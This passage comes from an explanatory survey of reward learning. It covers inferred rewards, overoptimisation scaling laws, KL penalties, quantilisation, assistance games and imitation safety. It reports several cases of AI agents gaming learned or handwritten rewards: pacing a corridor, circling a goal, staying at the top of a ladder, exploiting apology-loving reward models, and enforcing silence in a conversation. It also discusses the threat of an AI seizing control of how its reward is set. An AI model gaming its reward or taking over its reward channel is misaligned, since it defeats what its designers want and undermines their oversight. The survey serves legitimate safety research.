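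0.5 + 0.5³ + 0.5⁵ + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.67

because each term is 0.5² times the one before. Finishing is worth more, so an impatient walker who likes stepping right would finish. Stepping right is also the best action in the other cells. The inferred reward therefore accounts for every walk.

Now an agent optimises this reward with the correct discount of 0.9. Finishing from cell 4 still earns 1, but stepping back and forth is worth

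0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7

The agent paces between cells 3 and 4 forever and never takes the parcel, while a simple clone would fetch it every time. Pacing is the better choice at any discount above about 0.62, and at 0.99 it is worth about 50. Testing at the observer's assumed discount of 0.5 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would then behave exactly like the demonstrator.

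A patient walker steps right because each step brings the parcel closer. An observer who underestimates that patience has to explain the steps by an immediate benefit, and so records part of their value as reward. If the observer assumes a discount of 0, meaning that the walker cares only about the next step, the observer has to treat the whole benefit of an action as its immediate reward.

### Mistaking value for reward

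Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, calls this error the *conflation* of reward and value. An inferred reward conflates them if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) × R + β × V

where R is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy, and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The corridor agent that treated the values in the table as rewards had β = 1.

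Marklund and colleagues show how a common method of learning from human choices produces this error. A person compares two short stretches of behaviour and prefers the one that ends in a more promising position, but the method assumes that the person only adds up the rewards within each stretch. If the comparisons cover single steps and link all the states, then with unlimited data the fitted reward is V plus a constant. With longer stretches, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

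Van Roy uses the three-state environment described earlier as a counterexample to the idea that optimising the inferred reward does little harm. The idea is plausible because the inferred reward favours states that people value, so an agent might do the task as people would. Engineers also often reward progress on purpose, because it helps an agent learn faster. In the three-state environment, the agent starts in a waiting state, which it leaves with a small probability at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the waiting state.

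Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1% per step. An agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps per round and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. Now suppose the inferred reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under this reward, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 a step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 a step. An agent that optimises the inferred reward therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

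The harm depends on the environment as well as on the reward. Suppose that after each delivery in the corridor a new parcel appeared and the walker immediately started again in cell 2. Always walking right would then earn the inferred reward of 1 at every step, while pacing would earn it only at every second step, so the same wrong reward would produce the right behaviour.

It also helps to reward changes in value instead of the value of each position. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the difference in value between taking that action and taking the best one. In the corridor, the advantage is the shaped reward described earlier, which only penalises steps to the left and leaves the best policy unchanged. But Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues, who found that agents did poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

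### Agents that stop short of the goal

Games provide real examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in 2018, and Marklund and colleagues describe how it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high there because people expected progress to follow. In Private Eye, another agent moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests a separate error in which nearly catching the suspect also earned reward.

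Handwritten rewards can fail in the same way. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to circle the goal. In a boat race, another agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles through the same targets and never completed a lap.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually extend the time. A system that had learned to treat each one-minute success as a reward could keep asking for more of them, because a cured patient would provide none. They expect a provider would notice and fix this, but correcting the reward for one intermediate step would leave the others unchanged.

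A more general remedy is to model people's choices better. Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 that the learner score a stretch of behaviour by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. The learner would fit the reward and the value as two separate functions, so that an agent can optimise only the reward. This should remove the main cause of the confusion, provided people choose this way.

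### Why performance rises before it falls

Optimising a wrong reward often helps at first but can later do harm. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's return is linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation first moves in the direction of the inferred reward, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

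For example, a robot has an hour to divide between delivering parcels, tidying up and standing idle. Only deliveries matter, but the inferred reward gives 1 point per minute of delivering and 2 per minute of tidying. If the robot starts idle and follows the steepest increase in points, it adds two minutes of tidying for every minute of delivering. Deliveries rise until the hour is full, with 20 minutes spent on deliveries and 40 on tidying. After that, the robot can gain points only by replacing deliveries with tidying, so it ends with 60 minutes of tidying and no deliveries.

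Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in thousands of small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They created the wrong rewards by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. These rewards were randomly generated, so the percentage doesn't predict how often the effect will occur with a learned reward.

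### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

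They did this in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by

d = √KL(optimised policy‖starting policy)

and found that these formulas described the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

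α mainly determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly the errors take over. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. With about 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain drops to 0.75.

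Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The decline was smaller for larger proxies, which had a smaller β, and for proxies trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more.

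Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. The expected true score is then half the proxy score, so an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true score of 3. More optimisation still raises the expected true score, but only half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may continue to reward length even when making an answer longer no longer improves it.

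*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

### What newer studies find

More recent reward models still have this weakness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model exploited this pattern so persistently that training collapsed.

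Higher reward model accuracy on a fixed test doesn't reliably prevent overoptimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used these judges to train other models to write. Some judges answered directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak score from a gold model.

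In one run, training had raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer trained with this judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a writer trained with the untrained judge was at 542. On the usual Elo scale, the drop from 803 to 501 means the gold model would pick the earlier writer's stories over the later one's about 85% of the time.

This is good evidence that accuracy on fixed data poorly predicts how a judge performs under optimisation, but weaker evidence that reasoning is harmful. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, and the gold model was itself a direct judge, so it may have been biased towards judges like itself. The gold model matched readers' votes on only 79% of story pairs, and a follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

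Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, investigated how much additional data helps. They derive that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. The reasoning is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others, so an optimiser can at best find the best of those 2M. If the true scores are normally distributed, the expected best of N answers grows only as √(log N). Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation has no further information to use.

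Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n sampling. It closely fitted the highest gold scores reached with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), the 500-fold increase in comparisons raises it by only about 40%. They haven't yet tested the formula on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

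New data help more if they cover the answers the policy now gives. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model usually learns from the starting policy's answers, then has to score different answers as the policy changes. Standard methods may therefore not reach the best policy even with unlimited training data. The paper's method repeatedly makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers, without new labels.

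Researchers can also collect new judgements and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final score. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

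### How far this applies to demonstrations

Nearly all of these reward models learned from preferences, so the curves don't show how soon a reward inferred from demonstrations would fail. Preference data usually contain poor answers as well as good ones, which gives the model some evidence about what to avoid. Expert demonstrations cover less of the possible behaviour. But GAIL and AIRL keep updating the reward on the learner's own behaviour, so the learner can't exploit one fixed error for long. Rewards learned by other methods may therefore fail earlier or later than the frozen preference models did.

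The underlying problem in both cases is that the optimiser can leave the region where the data constrain the reward. Gao and colleagues also note that people's labels can differ from what they want. Demonstrations can have the same kind of error, but the experiments with gold models leave it out because a gold model is right by definition.

### When optimisation beats the demonstrator

Optimising an inferred reward is safe and useful if the reward is accurate enough everywhere the optimiser can reach. Suppose it is within ε of the true reward at every reachable step. With a discount of 0.9, the inferred return of any policy is then within ε/(1 − 0.9) = 10ε of its true return. The optimised policy has an inferred return at least as high as that of the truly best policy, and each of these inferred returns is off by at most 10ε, so the optimised policy's true return is at most 20ε below the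 best. With ε = 0.01, the learner will outperform any demonstrator whose true return is more than 0.2 below the best.

Reaching this accuracy usually takes information that separates the demonstrator's goals from their mistakes. Syed and Schapire showed in 2008 that knowing which features are good and which are bad can be enough. If we know that driving in the right lane is good and collisions are bad, a policy that drives in the right lane more and collides less than the demonstrator is better, whatever the exact weights.

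Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used a ranking instead. Their method, T-REX, starts with several demonstrations in order of quality, all of which may be poor. It trains a neural network to give higher total rewards to better runs, using the formula

P(run B is better than run A) = exp(R_B)/(exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

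where R_A and R_B are the runs' total inferred rewards. With totals of 2 and 3, the probability is 73%. Training raises the probability of the correct order, mostly on short excerpts from the runs. A separate agent then optimises the learned reward. If the reward has captured what improves from one run to the next, it can also recognise runs better than any it has seen.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by true score, and hid the on-screen score. They compared T-REX with GAIL and with a form of cloning that doesn't require the demonstrator's actions.

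| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four of them. In five games, the learned reward accurately predicted the scores of runs that were much better than the demonstrations. These results are strong evidence that an inferred reward can take a learner beyond its demonstrator. The comparison with GAIL is less informative, because earlier work had already found that adversarial methods fail on Atari.

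Results on the other three games were uneven. On Hero, the agent scored nothing, although the demonstrations reached 13,235. On Pong, the learned reward became higher for long games without a clear win or loss, much like the pacing in the corridor. On Q*bert, the learned reward predicted scores poorly, but the agent succeeded with a repeatable trick that nobody had demonstrated, which was to lure an enemy off the edge. A high score therefore doesn't by itself show that the learner inferred the goal correctly.

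The ranking gives T-REX information that ordinary demonstrations don't contain, but it doesn't have to be perfect. When people ranked the demonstrations by watching videos, they ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On simulated robots, the demonstrations came from an agent in training, and ranking them by when the agent produced them worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. When T-REX learned from human players' demonstrations ranked by true score, it beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

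### More capable optimisers

A more capable optimiser can reach more states, which makes it harder for a reward to be accurate in all of them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the limit in which an agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed reward on outcomes. Their results cover both handwritten and learned rewards.

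A humanoid robot with an untrained policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into a form that people would find terrible. In one analysis, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. Under the analysis's conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires the reward to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. The reward can't contain more of this information than the data the designer supplies, however cleverly a method processes that data.

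The argument assumes that nearly all outcomes are far worse for people than the outcome of doing nothing in particular. This is plausible for an agent that can change almost anything, but not for one that can only choose between two routes to work. The argument also assumes that the reward stays fixed, but Van Roy's notes suggest that the genie who granted King Midas's wish could have asked whether he wanted even his food to turn to gold. In the 2026 model, an agent with suitably limited capabilities can optimise the same imperfect reward and still avoid catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes.

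## Can optimisation be limited so that errors in the learned goal do little harm?

The optimiser of a wrong reward paced the corridor forever, but a clone of the demonstrator would have fetched the parcel. This suggests a compromise in which the system optimises the learned reward but keeps its policy close to the clone. A second approach is to keep many candidate rewards instead of relying on one guess.

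### Penalising distance from the clone

Developers of language models commonly start from a clone, the fine-tuned model, and then train it to maximise

E[r(y)] − β × KL(policy‖clone)

where r(y) is the learned reward for an answer y, and β sets the price of moving away from the clone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as typical for training on human feedback. The reward usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies to every token as β times the difference between the policy's and the clone's log-probabilities.

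For each prompt, the best policy has the same form as in Watson and colleagues' method, with the clone as the reference policy:

π*(y) = clone(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. We can check this by rewriting the objective as β log Z − β × KL(policy‖π*), which is highest when the policy equals π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the clone as a prior belief about good answers and the exponential of the reward as evidence that updates it.

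The formula also shows how errors in the reward affect the optimised policy. *GARDO* (2025) points out that the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under this policy is their ratio under the clone multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose the clone gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and that answer's reward is wrongly 5 points higher than every other answer's. With β = 1, its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its probability reaches 13%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 96%.

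The penalty rules out only answers that the clone never gives. For the rest, it limits how far the policy moves from the clone but not in which direction. For example, when a program checks answers and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor, including any wrong ones. If 5% of the clone's accepted answers are wrong, 5% of the optimised policy's accepted answers will be wrong too.

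Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. The training record is the same whichever of the accepted answers are wrong, so no method that relies on it alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers, which reversed a decline in correctness in a test on a language model.

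A penalty can even do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training happened to reduce the share of accepted answers that were wrong. A stronger penalty removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that the penalty limits how much a policy can learn.

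The size of the reward's largest errors also matters. If the clone gives a certain answer once in a million times and the reward overrates that answer by a million points, a policy that gives it once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves like the clone has an average reward about 1,000 higher, with a KL divergence from the clone of less than 0.01. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the clone. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty leads to ever more useful policies. The reward models Kwa et al. measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

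### Sampling from the clone's best actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit called *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The system ranks the clone's actions by learned reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to a fraction q of the clone's total probability. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to the clone's.

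Let D(a) be the clone's probability for an action and Q(a) the quantiliser's. An action in the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, because the kept probabilities have to sum to 1 again. An action on the boundary gets less than this, and the remaining actions get zero. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. For any measure of harm h(a) that is zero or positive,

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × h(a) / q

The right-hand side is the clone's expected harm divided by q. If 0.1% of the clone's actions are harmful and q is 1%, the quantiliser does harm at most 10% of the time. It reaches 10% only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. The proof doesn't use the reward, so the bound holds however wrong the reward is.

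Quantilisation also achieves the highest expected score of any policy with this guarantee. To guarantee at most 1/q times the clone's harm, whatever the harm turns out to be, a policy can give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q, since all the harm might come from that one action. The quantiliser gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

Best-of-100 sampling from the clone behaves similarly. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the best-of-n formula given earlier is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the clone, so the divergence here is at most about 3.6. The chance that at least one of the 100 draws is harmful is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), which cover a wider family of divergences, imply that no answer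 becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the clone.

A limit on the KL divergence alone is much weaker, because the divergence is an average and allows a few probabilities to grow enormously:

| Policy | KL from the clone | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0 | 0.1% |
| Best-of-100 | at most 3.6 | 9.5% |
| Quantiliser with q = 1% | at most 4.6 | 10% |
| Any policy with a KL of at most 4.6 | at most 4.6 | about 75% |

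The main objection to quantilisation is that its guarantee weakens as it becomes more useful. If the clone produces a brilliant plan only once in 10,000 attempts, q has to be about 0.01% before the system is likely to choose that plan. The bound on harm is then 10,000 times the clone's own rate of harm. If the clone's rate is 0.1%, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and the clone takes each 1% of the time, so it causes the disaster once in a million runs. A system that quantilises each step separately with q = 1% may take all three steps with certainty if the reward favours them. Quantilising complete runs with the same q would keep the risk to at most 1 in 10,000, but the system would have to find good complete runs among those the clone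 produces.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilisation beats both imitation and optimisation. Quantilisation has the best guarantee when the reward may overestimate the value of actions by any amount but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. If the reward can also underestimate it by any amount, only imitation has a guarantee, because dropping any of the demonstrator's actions might lose an enormous benefit that the reward missed.

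Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. In one, a hopping figure was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the optimisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers were trained to imitate the best-scoring demonstrations, and pinball had only 380 demonstrations in total, so a small q left very little data.

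*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) found a clearer benefit from quantilising in a grid where one tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An ordinary reinforcement learner spent nearly all its time on that tile. A quantilising agent collected a similar amount of displayed reward but much more true reward, though its results varied more.

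### Is staying close to the clone enough?

These limits measure distance from the cloned policy, but people trust the demonstrator's own policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the two policies matters a great deal for capable optimisers.

Part of the problem is the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Cloning makes KL(demonstrator‖clone) small and the penalty makes KL(policy‖clone) small, but together they don't limit KL(policy‖demonstrator). For example, if the clone occasionally steps left in cell 3 and the demonstrator never does, a policy identical to the clone has a divergence of zero from the clone but infinity from the demonstrator. Quantilisation has the same problem because its bound is a multiple of the clone's rate of harm, which can be above zero even if the demonstrator's is zero.

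In familiar situations, more demonstrations can make the clone's errors very rare. Cohen and colleagues' main result concerns new situations, and it applies even to an ideal clone. This clone is a Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrator's actions, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. The argument goes as follows:

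1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator well and add a clause: after some event E first happens, do whatever earns close to the maximum reward.
2. As long as E has never happened, the original and the altered program have made the same predictions, so the demonstrations can't count against the altered one.
3. If the clause adds d bits, the altered programs keep at least a share 2⁻ᵈ of the total weight. The clone therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least that probability once E happens.
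4. An optimiser can wait for E and then behave this way. The total KL cost is at most d × ln 2, however long it continues.

With d = 20, the clone gives this behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million, and an optimiser can switch to it permanently with a KL divergence from the clone of at most 13.9. The clause can be short because "search for the plan with the highest reward" is a short instruction, even if carrying it out takes a vast amount of computation.

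Further demonstrations help little, because they rule out only those clauses whose event has already happened, and simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the unprecedented road conditions that developers of self-driving cars still meet despite enormous datasets. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL budget hardly grows either.

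The result is worrying only if earning close to the maximum reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often is, because the surest way to keep the reward permanently high may be to take control of how it is set.

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and plain Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was another program's score for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from plain Mixtral at 10 or 20 per conversation.

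The agents learned to say nothing. A student's empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. With a budget of 20, the agent used much of it at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged plain Mixtral's teaching better than the budget-10 agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the budget-20 agent's in 88.7%.

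Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (e¹⁰ is about 22,000) contains a teacher who behaves like this. If they are right, the agent is much further from the writers of the training text than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they had no way to measure it.

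The experiment shows that an optimiser can easily push a learned predictor into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal plans are simple in general, because silence is simple for other reasons and the agent was too weak to plan anything dangerous.

In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter said that rewards also have to extend to new situations. If we know enough to judge a new situation by past rewards, the commenter argued, we can probably also tell what normal behaviour there would look like, so a penalty based on imitation may be no more limited than the reward. Another disagreed, because people can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if it involves steps they would never have taken themselves. I think the second point better explains why people want optimisers, but it also shows why they are hard to limit.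 A penalty strict enough to block unfamiliar harmful plans will also block many unfamiliar useful ones.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious clone, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed. It keeps every reasonably plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example, if the only options are left and right, and three models give left probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the clone gives left 0 and right 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator what to do. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the clone never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a KL limit relative to the clone is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator.

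The requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute this clone for a realistic task, so there are no experiments with it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a first approximation, though they wouldn't rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible.

### Planning for the worst candidate reward

Instead of limiting the policy, a system can keep every reward that might be right. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, start from Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the demonstrator:

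maximise over policies the minimum over w of w · (μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator))

Again, μ stands for the feature counts. Copying the demonstrator scores zero for every w, so the learner can always score at least zero. With information about which features are good, it can score higher.

Suppose a robot's reward is a weighted sum of parcels delivered and hours of battery left, with positive weights that sum to 1. The demonstrator delivers 4 parcels and leaves 2 hours. One policy delivers 6 and leaves 1 hour, and another delivers 3 and leaves 5 hours. Each policy is worse than the demonstrator under some weights. But a learner that uses the first policy four times in seven and the second the rest of the time averages 4.71 deliveries and 2.71 hours. It beats the demonstrator by 0.71 on both features, so its average reward is 0.71 higher whatever the weights are.

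If we didn't know whether deliveries were good or bad, any change in their number would do worse than the demonstrator under some weights, and the only safe choice would be to match the demonstrator's counts. The learner can do better because we can rule out some rewards. Ruling out rewards also makes the method vulnerable, because if collisions aren't among the features, the robot may achieve its better counts by driving into people.

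### Assistance games

Unlike a worst-case learner, the assistant in an *assistance game* tries to find out which reward is right. The assistant and a person act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal, updates these probabilities as it watches the person, and maximises its expected return. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016.

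An assistant that is unsure of its goal has a reason to ask. Suppose the parcel is back in cell 1, the assistant starts in cell 2, and the goal is equally likely to be "take the parcel" or "reach cell 5", each worth 1. Stepping left has an expected return of 0.5, and walking right has an expected return of 0.405. Asking takes one step, after which the assistant earns 1 or 0.81 depending on the answer, so the expected return from asking is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.81), or about 0.81. The assistant should ask first, unless it is already more than about 88% sure that the goal is the parcel.

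Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house to be built. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

A standard reinforcement-learning method mostly learned to build nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places the wrong block. In AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

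The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared several models with them. After ten minutes, the people had finished 80% of a house. A model that assumed near-optimal behaviour had finished 99%, while a behavioural clone had finished only 41%, probably because its errors accumulated. Combining the clone with planning raised its progress to 75%, and they used this combined model to train the final assistant.

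They compared it with two imitators on 1,000 houses. One predicted what a builder would do next. The other started from that predictor and learned to copy a human expert assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
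| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This test used the simulated person. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the second imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong blocks.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the methods learned from different information. The second imitator had only about nine recorded sessions with an expert assistant, while AssistanceZero could practise in a simulator that scored every block against the true plan. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't include an assistant trained on human feedback, because that method was hard to adapt to the game. The experiment shows that AssistanceZero can learn a goal from what people do, but not that it will ask before acting, because it had no way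 to ask a question in words.

They suggest training language models in the same way, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because it wouldn't be told the user's goal. But the judge would be another learned reward, and the assistant could exploit its errors.

### When the true goal isn't on the list

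AssistanceZero never faced an unfamiliar kind of goal, since its test houses came from the same collection as its training houses. An assistance game with the wrong list of goals can go badly even if the person keeps correcting the assistant, because a goal missing from the list has zero probability and Bayes' rule can't raise it. Suppose the person in the corridor example only wants the walker to stay out of cell 1, where the floor is wet, and doesn't care about the parcel or cell 5. If the person blocks the way to cell 1, the assistant counts this as evidence for cell 5. After enough corrections, it becomes almost certain of a goal the person doesn't have and stops asking.

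A wrong model of the person can cause the same kind of error, as when the procrastinating writer's delays looked like indifference. A longer list of goals helps, but it makes planning harder and, under a worst-case method, leaves less room to improve on the demonstrator.

KL penalties and quantilisation don't need such a list. The quantiliser's bound covers the wet floor even if nobody thought of it, as long as the clone rarely goes there.

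## Would a very capable imitator of humans be safe?

KL penalties and quantilisation both rely on the clone being mostly harmless. A developer could also drop the learned reward and let the clone act on its own. Christiano considers this idea in *Against mimicry*, describing an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The main attraction is that the agent "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place.

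### The case for safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, develop this idea into an argument about human extinction. By an imitator they mean a supervised learning algorithm that developers train to imitate humans, in other words a behavioural clone. The argument doesn't cover reinforcement learners or similar agents that plan over the long term. It has four steps:

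1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans with such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

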